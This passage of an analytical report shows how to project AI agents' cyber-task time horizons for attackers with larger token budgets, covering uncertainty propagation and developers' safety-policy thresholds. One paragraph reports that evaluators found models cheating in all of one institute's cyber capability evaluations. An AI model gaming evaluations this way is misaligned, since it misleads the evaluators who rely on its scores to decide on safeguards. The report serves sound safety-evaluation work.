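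The two-hour starting point may be too low. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, yet a two-hour horizon means that fitted success is below 80% on three-hour tasks. These can both be true if the model fails a good share of shorter tasks, or if the trend line underestimates the newest models. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. If the starting point were 3 hours, the same 14-hour result would imply an exchange rate of 0.78.

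Errors in the human times have a similar effect. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, including few of the six longest, and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If the estimates for long tasks were 50% too high, the 14 hours would be 9.3, which also gives 0.78. This error would affect b as well, because AISI's trend uses the same tasks.

All of these measurements come from cyber tasks, where an agent can usually tell whether its exploit worked, and AISI's test confirmed the result. McFadyen and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added 25.2 percentage points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. An attacker working on a task whose outcome is slow or hard to observe, such as a biological experiment, should expect extra tokens to help less than they did in these cyber tasks.

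Some of the measured successes may also come from cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Longer runs give a model more opportunities to find a shortcut, so cheating could inflate the score at 50 million tokens more than the score at 2.5 million.

The most basic weakness is that the inputs were chosen after AISI published its result. The ranges for s and b are wide enough that almost any plausible result would have fallen within the projection. With s between 0.5 and 1 and b between 1.5 and 2.5, the method projects anything from 3.9 to 19 hours. A result of 14 hours fits that range, but 5 or 18 hours would fit too.

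A better test would fix both inputs and publish a projection before anyone runs the larger budget. AISI is developing forecasting methods that would produce such predictions. The test would also need harder tasks. AISI's cyber ranges are longer, and *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on them when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. But there are too few ranges to estimate a time horizon, and without a horizon or a scaling curve for ranges, an evaluator can't compare those gains with the projection.

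Newer results make the need for longer tasks more pressing. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The worked example's 50 million tokens would be a modest budget for an attacker with a comparable target. Using 73.1 million instead raises r from 1.30 to 1.47 and the central projection from 8 hours to 9.6.

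## How does uncertainty pass through the three steps?

The projection of 8 hours for an attacker with 50 million tokens treats the budget ratio, the exchange rate and the slope as exact. With a plausible spread for each, the 90% range is about 3 to 29 hours. Even if the exchange rate and the slope were known exactly, the range would still be 4 to 16 hours, because nobody knows exactly how many tokens the attacker will use.

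The calculations below use these inputs, all illustrative:

| Input | Central value | Standard deviation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ratio r (OOM) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Exchange rate s | 0.7 | 0.2 | 29% |
| Slope b (doublings per OOM) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 23% |

The spread in r is the 0.4 OOM estimated earlier for the modest attacker. For s, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 is deliberately wider than the working range of 0.5 to 1. It puts 16% of the probability below 0.5 and 7% above 1, which allows for the rates of 0.47 and 1.14 that the measured cyber cases can imply. When an analyst knows only the limits of a quantity, the usual choice is a rectangular distribution, which makes every value between them equally likely. Between 0.5 and 1, that would give a standard deviation of 0.14.

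The spread in b could come from a 10% error in the trend and a 20% error in the growth of effective compute, which combine to 22%, though that may be optimistic. *Think Fast* estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. With agentic tasks included, the doubling time is 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612. If that is a 95% interval, the relative error is about 35%. The paper's main estimate barely changes when any one model is left out, so AISI's similar check does not show that its own trend is precise.

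### Why errors are easier to handle in logarithms

In ordinary units, an attacker with R times the tokens gets the equivalent of R^s times the effective compute, so an error in s sits in an exponent. In logarithms, each step after the first is a multiplication:

gain in doublings = r × s × b

Budget errors are also roughly symmetric on a log scale. If an analyst thinks the attacker will spend 50 million tokens, give or take a factor of 2.5, the range is 20 to 125 million. The low end is 30 million below the estimate and the high end is 75 million above it, but both are 0.4 orders of magnitude away. The same applies at the end of the calculation, where one extra doubling changes 8 hours to 16 and one fewer changes 8 hours to 4.

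### The variance of a product

For two independent quantities, the exact variance of the product is:

Var(r × s) = r²σ_s² + s²σ_r² + σ_r²σ_s²

Here r and s stand for the central values and each σ for a standard deviation. For the margin this gives 0.0676 + 0.0784 + 0.0064 = 0.1524, so the standard deviation is 0.39 OOM. A symmetric 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way:

0.91 ± 1.645 × 0.39, or 0.27 to 1.55 OOM

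The attacker's extra tokens are therefore worth somewhere between about 2 and 36 times the effective compute, with a central value of about 8.

Adding the slope makes a product of three quantities, and the exact variance has a compact form:

Var(r × s × b) = (r² + σ_r²)(s² + σ_s²)(b² + σ_b²) − r²s²b²

With the example's numbers, the variance of the gain is 1.85 × 0.53 × 5.09 − 4.01 = 0.98. The gain is 2.0 ± 0.99 doublings, with a 90% range of 0.37 to 3.63. Starting from 2 hours, the horizon would grow to between 2.6 and 25 hours.

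The first-order approximation is less exact but shows where the uncertainty comes from. It belongs to the law of propagation of uncertainty in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to uncertainty from a joint committee of international measurement bodies. The law multiplies each input's standard deviation by how much the result changes per unit of that input, then squares and adds the results. For a product, this means adding the squared relative errors:

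(σ_gain / gain)² ≈ (σ_r / r)² + (σ_s / s)² + (σ_b / b)²

= 0.095 + 0.082 + 0.052 = 0.228

The square root is 0.48, and 48% of 2.0 doublings is 0.96 doublings. The budget ratio contributes about 42% of the variance, the exchange rate 36% and the slope 23%. The shares add to 101% because of rounding.

The approximation always gives a smaller variance than the exact formula, as Goodman showed for products of two quantities. The excess of the exact variance over the approximate one, as a fraction of the approximate one, is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the squared relative errors. For the margin, those reciprocals are 10.6 and 12.3, so the excess is 4.4%. Including the slope raises it to about 8%, which is too small to matter here, but the excess grows quickly when any two inputs are very uncertain.

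The exchange rate could easily be a large source of uncertainty. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, scores rose by 11.9 points on average, with a spread of 10.4 points between models. On FrontierMath, the spread was also almost as large as the gain. If the exchange rate varied by 90% from model to model, it would account for about 85% of the variance, and the first-order gain would be 2.0 ± 2.0 doublings. Part of that variation comes from mixing older and newer models, so an evaluator who takes the rate from recent models of similar ability should see less of it. But a rate taken from a very different model could need an error much larger than 0.2.

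### Running the calculation as a simulation

When errors are large, or the model has limits that a product ignores, a Monte Carlo simulation is safer. It draws random values for the inputs, repeats the calculation many times and looks at the spread of the results. The guide has a supplement on the method, republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The procedure below follows that supplement, with scenarios and limits added for this problem:

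1. Assign a distribution to each input and record the reason for choosing it. If two inputs depend on each other, assign them a joint distribution.
2. Choose the number of trials. With 100,000 trials, the random error in the average gain is about 0.003 doublings. Four times as many trials would halve it.
3. In each trial, draw a scenario for the shape of the curve, then a starting horizon and values of r, s and b.
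4. Apply the limits. For example, set negative exchange rates to zero and stop counting extra tokens at the plateau.
5. Calculate the projected horizon, starting horizon × 2^(r × s × b).
6. Sort the results. The middle value is the median, and a 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.
7. Repeat with new random draws, and use more trials if the ends of the range move noticeably.

The simulated gains are skewed, which the symmetric range doesn't show. If all three inputs are one standard deviation high, the gain is 1.7 × 0.9 × 2.7 = 4.1 doublings, 2.1 above the central value. If all three are one standard deviation low, the gain is 0.8, only 1.2 below it. The table compares three ways of treating the same central values and standard deviations, with the starting horizon fixed at 2 hours.

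| Treatment | Middle of the range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance, symmetric range | 8.0 hours | 2.6 to 25 hours |
| Three normal inputs | 7.2 hours | 3.2 to 29 hours |
| Three lognormal inputs | 6.9 hours | 3.6 to 29 hours |

In the skewed results, both ends of the range are higher and the middle is lower. The last two rows differ only because of the shape of the input distributions, which an evaluator rarely knows, so two significant figures are enough for a reported range.

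An evaluator should summarise the simulation by its percentiles rather than by the average horizon in hours. With three normal inputs, the true average is infinite because rare trials in which all the inputs are very high produce extremely long horizons. A computer will still give a finite average, but its value depends on which rare trials came up. OIML notes that some distributions have no mean, while a range with a stated probability always exists.

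Limits on the margin matter more for better-funded attackers. Villalobos and Atkinson expect a single technique to save about 1 OOM of training compute, and combinations to save around 2 to 3 OOM. In the example, only about 1% of trials give a margin above 2 OOM, so a limit there would hardly change the range of margins. For the well-funded attacker with r = 4.30, applying an exchange rate of 0.7 to the whole ratio gives a central margin of 3.0 OOM. That is the top of what they expect, so most of the upper half of the distribution would be implausible.

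A plateau makes the first-order formula fail in a different way. If extra tokens stop helping at ten times the evaluator's budget, or 25 million tokens, the attacker is already past that point at the central estimate of r = 1.3. A slightly larger or smaller budget then makes no difference, so the formula assigns the attacker's budget none of the variance. In a simulation, however, 23% of trials have an attacker who stops short of the plateau, and the average gain is 1.46 doublings, compared with 1.54 if every attacker reached it. The law of propagation requires a model that changes smoothly around the central estimate, whereas the Monte Carlo method only needs one without jumps.

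### When the inputs share an error

The formulas so far assume that an error in one input says nothing about errors in the others. That fails if an evaluator estimates s and b from the same benchmark. Let h be the gain in doublings per OOM of tokens, and t the gain per OOM of training compute. Then:

s = h / t and b = t

If the evaluator overestimates t by 20%, b is 20% too high and s is 17% too low. These errors cancel in the product of b and s, which equals h.

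In practice the two estimates usually share only part of their data. A correlation ρ between them adds one term to the first-order formula:

2 × ρ × (σ_s / s) × (σ_b / b)

With ρ = −0.5, the correlation term is −0.065, which lowers the sum of squared relative errors from 0.228 to 0.163 and the spread from 0.96 to 0.81 doublings. A shared error of about 18% in the training slope would produce that correlation.

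The correlation also shifts the average slightly. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969), in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables*, build on Goodman's exact variance for dependent quantities. If s and b are jointly normal with covariance c:

mean of s × b = (s × b) + c

Var(s × b) = s²σ_b² + b²σ_s² + 2sbc + σ_s²σ_b² + c²

Here c is −0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the average of s × b is 1.49 instead of 1.54. Multiplying by r, which is still independent of both, gives 1.94 ± 0.82 doublings.

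Avoiding the correlation is often easier than estimating it. OIML suggests rewriting dependent inputs in terms of more basic, independent quantities, which here means drawing h and t in each trial and calculating s and b from them. Sometimes t then drops out. For example, AISI's rise from 2 to 14 hours gives s × b directly, as 2.16 doublings per OOM of tokens, so an evaluator who relies on it should not add b's error to the range.

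Correlations between the inputs can widen or narrow the range. Training on long agentic work could improve both a model's horizon and its use of extra tokens, in which case a steep trend and a high exchange rate would go together. A correlation of +0.5 between them would widen the spread to 1.08 doublings. The budget ratio and the exchange rate are probably negatively correlated, because extra tokens bring diminishing returns and a larger budget therefore has a lower average rate. With ρ = −0.3 between r and s, and b independent, the spread would narrow to 0.84 doublings. An evaluator who cannot tell which effect is larger can run the simulation at several correlations to see how much the answer changes.

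### The error in the starting score

The measured horizon of 2 hours is itself an estimate. In logarithms it adds to the gain instead of multiplying it:

log2(projected horizon) = log2(measured horizon) + r × s × b

If the errors are independent, their variances add. For illustration, a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings in the measured horizon gives it a 90% range of about 1 to 4 hours. The combined standard deviation is then √(0.98 + 0.36) = 1.16 doublings, and the symmetric range for the projection widens from 2.6–25 hours to about 2.1–30 hours.

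AISI's method offers a model for measuring this error. AISI puts uncertainty bands around each model's time horizon using 1,000 "hierarchical resamples of tasks/runs", and plots the central 50% and 95% of the results. A bootstrap of this kind imitates repeating the whole test:

1. Draw tasks at random from the suite, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some tasks appear twice or more, and others not at all.
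2. For each drawn task, draw its runs at random, again with replacement.
3. Fit the success curve to the resampled results and read off the horizon.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and take percentiles of the horizons.

Resampling in two levels matters because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Consider six long tasks with five runs each and an average success rate of 80%. Treating the 30 runs as independent gives a standard error of 7 percentage points. If half of the variance comes from differences between tasks, the real standard error is 13 points:

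standard error² = (variance between tasks / number of tasks) + (variance between runs / total runs)

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's time-horizon plot, also records each task's family. If several tasks in a family are variants of one problem, an evaluator should draw whole families first, or the uncertainty bands will be too narrow.

The method works poorly for the strongest models. AISI's bands for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend far upwards because the models failed so rarely on the suite's longest tasks, and GPT-5.5's failures there were all on one task. About 37% of resamples of the 71 tasks omit that task, which leaves GPT-5.5 with no failures on long tasks. Little in the data then brings the fitted curve down to 80%, so the horizon can become very long.

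A single standard deviation therefore summarizes a strong model's starting score poorly. Each trial of the simulation can instead draw one of the 1,000 bootstrap horizons, which keeps the long upper tail. If the evaluator fitted the slope to results from the same suite, each trial should take the horizon and the slope from the same resample, because an unusually hard set of tasks would affect both.

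The bands leave out some errors. The bootstrap simulates drawing new tasks from the same distribution, but an attacker's tasks may come from a different one. It also keeps the human times fixed, even though AISI relied on expert estimates for most of them. An evaluator could draw a new human time for each task in every resample, with a wider spread for estimated times than for measured ones. *Think Fast* found its doubling time robust to different assumptions about these errors but described absolute horizons as noisy, which suggests that errors in human times affect the starting score more than the slope.

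### Uncertainty about the shape of the curve

A bootstrap refits the same kind of curve to each resample, so it cannot reveal that the curve has the wrong shape. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which set out METR's method, describes its logistic fit as fairly good but reports a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and longer ones. The short tasks come from a different suite, and resampling them would reproduce the jump every time.

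Even a perfect fit would leave the underlying process uncertain. Fogelson and colleagues explained horizons with a fixed chance of error at every step. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that processes in which the risk of failure rises or falls during a task can produce the same time-horizon curve. Repeated runs help distinguish these processes. In Zhao's model, two runs are as likely to both succeed on a task as one run is to succeed on a task 1/k doublings longer. With a constant risk of failure, k is 1, so two successes on a two-hour task are as likely as one success on a four-hour task. If k is 2, they are as likely as one success on a 2.8-hour task.

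Zhao's estimates suggest that k is above 1 for the five models studied, but in METR's data the result depends on how the human times were obtained. A high k could also mean that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, and telling the two explanations apart would require experiments on the same task at several lengths. Until then, a curve that fits well up to 12 hours gives limited support for a projection of 20 hours.

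One way to include this uncertainty is a mixture of scenarios, each with its own weight. These weights are illustrative, and so are the figures for the early plateau:

| Scenario | Weight | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, b = 2.2 | 60% | 2.0 ± 0.99 |
| The past year's faster trend, b = 3.4 | 25% | 3.1 ± 1.53 |
| Early plateau | 15% | 0.3 ± 0.2 |

The total variance is the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance between their central values:

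total variance = Σ w_i σ_i² + Σ w_i (g_i − g)²

Here w_i is a scenario's weight, g_i its central gain and g the weighted average gain. The two parts are 1.18 and 0.73, which gives a standard deviation of 1.38 doublings. The average gain is still 2.0, but the 90% range for the horizon widens to roughly 2.3 to 48 hours. Averaging the three slopes first and running one simulation would miss this widening, so each trial has to draw one scenario and use it throughout.

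The weights need evidence from similar tasks. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score is still rising at the token limit:

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

Growth below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens counts as weak. On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, which justifies giving an early plateau a low weight. For tasks like those in HealthBench, a plateau should get most of the weight.

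The way failed runs end is another, weaker clue. Without feedback on their answers, 94% of FrontierMath runs ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and 6% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, 35% ran out of tokens. Runs that stop early suggest that a larger budget would add little, but McFadyen's team used an automatic rule to stop repetitive runs, so some of those models might have found a new approach if allowed to continue.

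The scenarios also go out of date. For models released over the past year, AISI finds the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Even at AISI's slower estimate from February, 2.55 doublings a year, the gap between results at the two budgets would widen by 1.5 doublings a year. A value of s × b measured six months ago would then be about 0.8 doublings too low at this budget ratio. Because this error has a known direction, a wider symmetric range would not correct it.

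### What more testing can reduce

More testing can narrow the estimates of s and b, but an evaluator learns almost nothing from it about how much money an attacker has. The table shows the spread that remains from s and b when the attacker's budget is fixed at the 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile of the example's distribution. The starting horizon is again exactly 2 hours.

| Attacker's tokens per attempt | r | Central projection | 90% range from s and b |
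|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 0.64 | 4.0 hours | 2.6 to 6.0 hours |
| 50 million | 1.30 | 8.0 hours | 3.4 to 19 hours |
| 228 million | 1.96 | 16 hours | 4.5 to 58 hours |

Errors in s and b grow with the budget ratio because they multiply it. Averaged over all attackers, s and b account for 61% of the total variance, and differences between attackers for 39%. (The attacker's first-order share was 42%. The exact split gives s and b the part of the variance that comes from large budgets magnifying their errors.)

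Showing the rows separately is usually more useful than merging them. A range that is wide because of poor measurement is a reason to test more, while one that is wide because attackers vary is a reason to decide which attackers matter. A decision-maker who sees only a merged range of 3 to 29 hours cannot tell which problem they face.

In this example, testing the exchange rate more precisely reduces the uncertainty more than testing the slope more precisely. Halving the error in the exchange rate cuts the first-order spread from 0.96 to 0.82 doublings, while halving the error in the slope cuts it to 0.87. For the starting score, adding tasks reduces the error more than adding runs. With six long tasks and five runs each, doubling the runs lowers the standard error from 13 to 12 points, while doubling the tasks lowers it to 9. Both options add 30 runs, but writing long tasks and timing experts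 on them costs far more than running a model again. Evaluators can choose between more tasks and more runs by checking whether their existing runs on each task agree.

If testing removed every error in s and b, the spread in r would still leave a standard deviation of 0.62 doublings, or a range of 4 to 16 hours. An evaluator can reduce some of that spread. In the example, uncertainty about token prices makes up 36% of the variance in r, and an evaluator can learn the real price of long runs from its own bills. Knowing that price exactly would narrow the range to about 4.6 to 14 hours. Narrowing it further would take information about attackers' money and targets, which has to come from intelligence work or records of past attacks.

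## Should the reported margin be central or conservative?

An evaluator should report both. A central estimate is better for forecasting and comparing models, and an upper quantile is better for deciding whether a model needs safeguards. In the worked example, the central estimate of the projected horizon is 8 hours and the 95th percentile is about 25 hours.

Upper quantiles are a poor basis for comparing models because they mix a model's ability with how precisely the evaluator measured it. Suppose two models have the same central projection of 8 hours, but the evaluator has halved the error in the exchange rate for one of them. Its 95th percentile falls from 25 hours to 21, so the better-tested model looks less capable.

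A central estimate is a poor basis for deciding on safeguards because the true value is higher almost half the time. Missing a dangerous model usually does far more harm than adding safeguards to a harmless one, and a central estimate doesn't reflect that difference.

### Stacking worst cases

A common way to be cautious is to choose a pessimistic value for every input. In the example, the 95th percentiles are 1.96 for the budget ratio, 1.03 for the exchange rate and 3.02 for the slope. Multiplying them gives 6.1 doublings, which raises a 2-hour horizon to 136 hours. The 95th percentile of the joint result is only about 3.6 doublings, or 25 hours.

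If the inputs are independent, all three are that high only once in 8,000 draws (0.05³). The total can also reach 6.1 doublings in other ways, for example when one input is extreme and the others are moderately high. With normal inputs, the total reaches that level about once in 600 draws, while a reader who sees the label "95th percentile" would expect once in 20.

The error grows with each input added. Adding the uncertainty in the starting horizon at its 95th percentile raises the stacked figure from 136 hours to about 270 hours, while the joint figure rises only from 25 to 30 hours. Stacking would be right only if the inputs always rose and fell together.

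An evaluator can get a quick conservative figure without a simulation by setting each input at about its 80th percentile. In the example this gives 26 hours, close to the joint 95th percentile. The shortcut depends on having three independent inputs with similar relative errors, so it needs rechecking if the inputs change.

An evaluator can also stack conservative assumptions in stages, first assuming an attacker at the 95th percentile of spending (228 million tokens) and then taking the 95th percentile of the remaining uncertainty, which gives 58 hours. Deliberately choosing a well-funded attacker is reasonable, but the report then has to present 58 hours as a figure for that attacker, not as the 95th percentile over all attackers.

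### Deciding at a 16-hour threshold

Suppose a developer has decided that a model with a horizon above 16 hours needs stronger safeguards. The central projection of 8 hours passes, and the 95th percentile of 25 hours fails. Reaching 16 hours takes three doublings, about one standard deviation above the central gain, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 16%. (A simulation that keeps the skew gives 15%.)

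Whether 16% is high enough to act on depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that the model exceeds the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards and L the loss they would avoid if it does. Leaving out the safeguards costs p × L on average, and adding them costs C, so the developer should act when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

At a 16% probability, safeguards are worth having if the loss avoided, L, is more than about six times their cost. L must include the chances that somebody attempts an attack and that the safeguards fail to stop it. The rule also treats every horizon above 16 hours as equally bad. If the harm keeps growing with the horizon, the developer should average the loss over the whole distribution, which gives more weight to the upper tail.

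Comparing any fixed quantile with the threshold implicitly assumes a value for C / L. The table shows this value for three ways of reporting, along with the measured horizon at which each would trigger safeguards. The last column uses AISI's February estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months.

| Figure compared with 16 hours | Loss avoided, relative to cost, that justifies it | Measured horizon that triggers action | How much earlier than the central estimate |
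|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | about 2 times | 4 hours | – |
| Joint 95th percentile | 20 times | 1.3 hours | 8 months |
| Stacked 95th percentiles | about 600 times | 14 minutes | 19 months |

Some developers may believe a loss 600 times the cost is realistic, since the harm could be catastrophic. They can reach the same decision more openly by using the joint distribution and acting when the probability reaches one in 600.

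A developer can also start from a limit on total risk. One example in METR's 2024 protocol is keeping the risk of catastrophe below 1% over a developer's lifetime, which may require keeping it below 0.1% for the next few scale-ups. If the model has a 16% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of catastrophe given that it does must be below about 0.6% to keep the risk below 0.1%.

The threshold may already be cautious. METR suggests setting it from the lowest plausible capability of a dangerous agent, so comparing it with the 95th percentile of the projection combines two worst cases. Suppose 16 hours is only the 5th percentile of the horizon at which a model becomes dangerous, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The median is then 50 hours, and the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 16% to about 3%. A developer whose C / L is 5% would act at 16% but not at 3%.

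### METR's confidence rule and one-hour bound

METR's protocol covers safety cases that depend on being 95% confident that a model is below a threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of each task, the developer reruns all the tasks until the interval lies below it. The developer corrects for early stopping, because each rerun is another chance to pass by luck. If the interval does not end up below the threshold, the developer treats the model as above it.

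METR wrote the rule for random variation between runs, but more runs don't reduce uncertainty about an attacker's spending. In the example, that uncertainty alone puts the upper end of the range at the 16-hour threshold. Under the rule, the developer would have to treat the model as above the threshold unless someone learned more about attackers or the evaluator tested at a larger budget.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has a similar default. If the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a capability threshold, it acts as though the model has passed the threshold. The company accepts that it may do this for a substantial period while models are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

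Under METR's bound, a chance of catastrophe above 0.1% seems unlikely if the measured horizon is below one hour and the scale-up is at most 4x. METR called the bound a "very conservative ante".

The bound looks less conservative once inference is counted. The 4x scale-up alone lengthens a one-hour horizon to about 2.5 hours. An attacker with 20 times the evaluator's tokens gains another 8x in effective compute, for a total of 32x, which lengthens the horizon to about 10 hours. The shortfall would have been smaller under METR's more generous token limits.

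### A case on the threshold

A dispute over Anthropic's models in late 2026 shows how much the choice can matter when the central estimate is close to a threshold. The threshold was for automated AI research, and one way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about 2 times as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

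If that uncertainty is roughly symmetric on a log scale, the chance that progress had at least doubled is close to 50%. A report of only the central estimate would leave the question open, and a report of the upper end would put the models well past the threshold. (Anthropic's definition uses a different baseline, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.)

Days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. In its filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest released model, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy allows a decision based on a forecast, because progress that the company either observes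 or expects can meet the threshold.

### Fixed multiples of effective compute

Some developers' policies have used a fixed multiple of effective compute instead of an estimate. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests at every 4x increase in effective compute or every three months, and a 6x buffer between a tested model and a capability threshold. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every 2x increase. The table converts each multiple into a projected horizon for a model with a measured horizon of 2 hours, using the slope of 2.2.

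| Allowance | Multiple | OOM | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first testing interval | 2x | 0.30 | 3.2 hours |
| Anthropic's testing interval, METR's scale-up | 4x | 0.60 | 5.0 hours |
| Anthropic's first buffer | 6x | 0.78 | 6.6 hours |
| Computed margin, central | 8x | 0.91 | 8.0 hours |
| Computed margin, 95th percentile | 36x | 1.55 | 21 hours |

These multiples cover only a developer's further training, so the developer also needs room for an attacker's extra tokens. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model could be 6x below a threshold in effective compute when tested and then gain 4x before the next test, leaving a margin of 1.5x. At an exchange rate of 0.7, an attacker with only 1.8 times the evaluator's tokens would use up that margin.

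The 16-hour threshold has the same problem. The central projection of 8 hours is one doubling short, or 0.45 OOM (2.8x) of effective compute. If the developer keeps training and tests again only at 4x, the projection crosses the threshold between tests. At 1.18 OOM a year, it would cross in under five months, also before a six-month deadline.

A 6x allowance is also less than the central margin for this modest attacker. Given the spread in the margin, there is about a 63% chance that the extra tokens are worth more than 6x. A fixed multiple stays the same when token prices fall or the evaluator raises its token limit. If the evaluator tested at 50 million tokens, the central margin would be zero, but the fixed multiple would still be 6x.

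Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy measured effective compute by performance on relevant tasks. It required comprehensive testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested, meaning an increase of at least 4x in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or six months of better elicitation. If the same measure were applied to inference, a model with 50 million tokens would count as notably more capable than the same model with 2.5 million, because the difference is worth about 8x in effective compute. The policy asked for enough testing resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers", but did not specify an amount.

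Anthropic found the 6x buffer hard to apply. It reported on its policy updates page in October 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. The company had relied on observations and rough predictions because its methods could not produce confident predictions, and it thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The revised policy replaced the buffer with informal forecasts.

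Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, nor its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has a testing interval or a buffer in effective compute. Version 3.1 uses multiples only to illustrate a doubled rate of progress, which would be about 81x a year if the normal rate were 9x. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. At 1.18 OOM a year, effective compute would grow by about 2x in three months and 3.9x in six, so the longest gap allows roughly the same growth as the old 4x rule.

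Anthropic said it dropped the buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say exactly how large it should be. The example supports this, since its 90% range runs from 2x to 36x. But uncertainty about the right size is a reason to publish a range, and if a policy states no allowance, outsiders have nothing to check.

### False alarms and credibility

The main objection to conservative reporting is that most of its alarms will be false. If a developer adds safeguards because the 95th percentile exceeds 16 hours, but the chance of exceeding 16 hours is 16%, the safeguards will be unnecessary about five times in six. They can slow down legitimate users and take staff away from other safety work.

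Repeated false alarms can also weaken the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's first policy used a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made this a checkpoint for more testing instead, because it had concluded that capabilities at the original level would not require those safeguards. The same revision dropped tests specified in advance, partly because they could be too conservative. Both changes may have been sensible, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer is correcting a premature alarm or avoiding an inconvenient one.

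When METR proposed its protocol, it recognized that a developer that crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to design new tests that give the result it wants. METR still recommended being very conservative at first, because crossing a threshold need not trigger the most expensive response. Often the right response is to pause and build better tests instead of paying for safeguards against a risk that may not exist.

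That answers much of the objection, because it lowers C. A test costing a few thousand dollars is worth running even if the chance of danger is very small, whereas a long release delay is justified only if the chance is much higher. A policy can therefore set several triggers on one distribution, with illustrative levels of 2% for more testing, 10% for restricted access and 30% for a halt. The reply is weaker when every alarm leads to a halt. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under a rule like that, a stacked estimate would soon put pressure on the developer to change either the estimate or the rule. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026, though it cited competition between developers, not false alarms.

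Anthropic has also used a less demanding response. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research, but found that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Conservative figures are more credible when they come with the central estimate and a stated probability. An evaluator who publishes "8 hours, with a 5% chance of more than 25" can check that claim against later high-budget tests. Over many projections, about one in 20 results should exceed the 95th percentile, and if none do, the estimates are too cautious.

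### What to publish

A reader needs enough information to repeat the calculation and to replace any input they disagree with. The evaluator should publish:

- the model version, the measured score, the token limit and the date of the test
- the central value and distribution of each input, with a reason for each and any assumed correlations
- the central margin and projection, stating whether the projection is a median or comes from the central inputs
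- the joint 95th percentile and the chance of exceeding each threshold
- the probability at which the developer will act, fixed before the results are known
- the date by which the evaluator will repeat the calculation

For the example, that could read: "In October 2026, the model had an 80% horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For an attacker with a median of 50 million tokens, the central margin is 0.91 OOM and the projected horizon is 8 hours. The joint 95th percentile is 25 hours, and the chance of exceeding 16 hours is 16%. We will repeat the estimate by January 2027." Three months is a short interval, but at the growth rates assumed here, the central projection would cross the threshold in less than six months.

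Some inputs may be too sensitive to publish, such as intelligence about a particular group's budget. METR's review of Anthropic's report is a useful model. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. An evaluator can withhold an attacker's budget and still publish the resulting ratio, its spread and how much the conclusion depends on the withheld budget.

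## When does the conversion fail, and when is direct measurement better?

The projection of 8 hours assumes that extra tokens keep helping from the evaluator's budget up to the attacker's, that the attacker spends them roughly as the experiments behind the exchange rate did, and that the rate fits the model under test. An evaluator can check each assumption with a modest number of longer runs. Those runs often give the answer directly, making the conversion to training compute unnecessary.

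### Do the gains last up to the attacker's budget?

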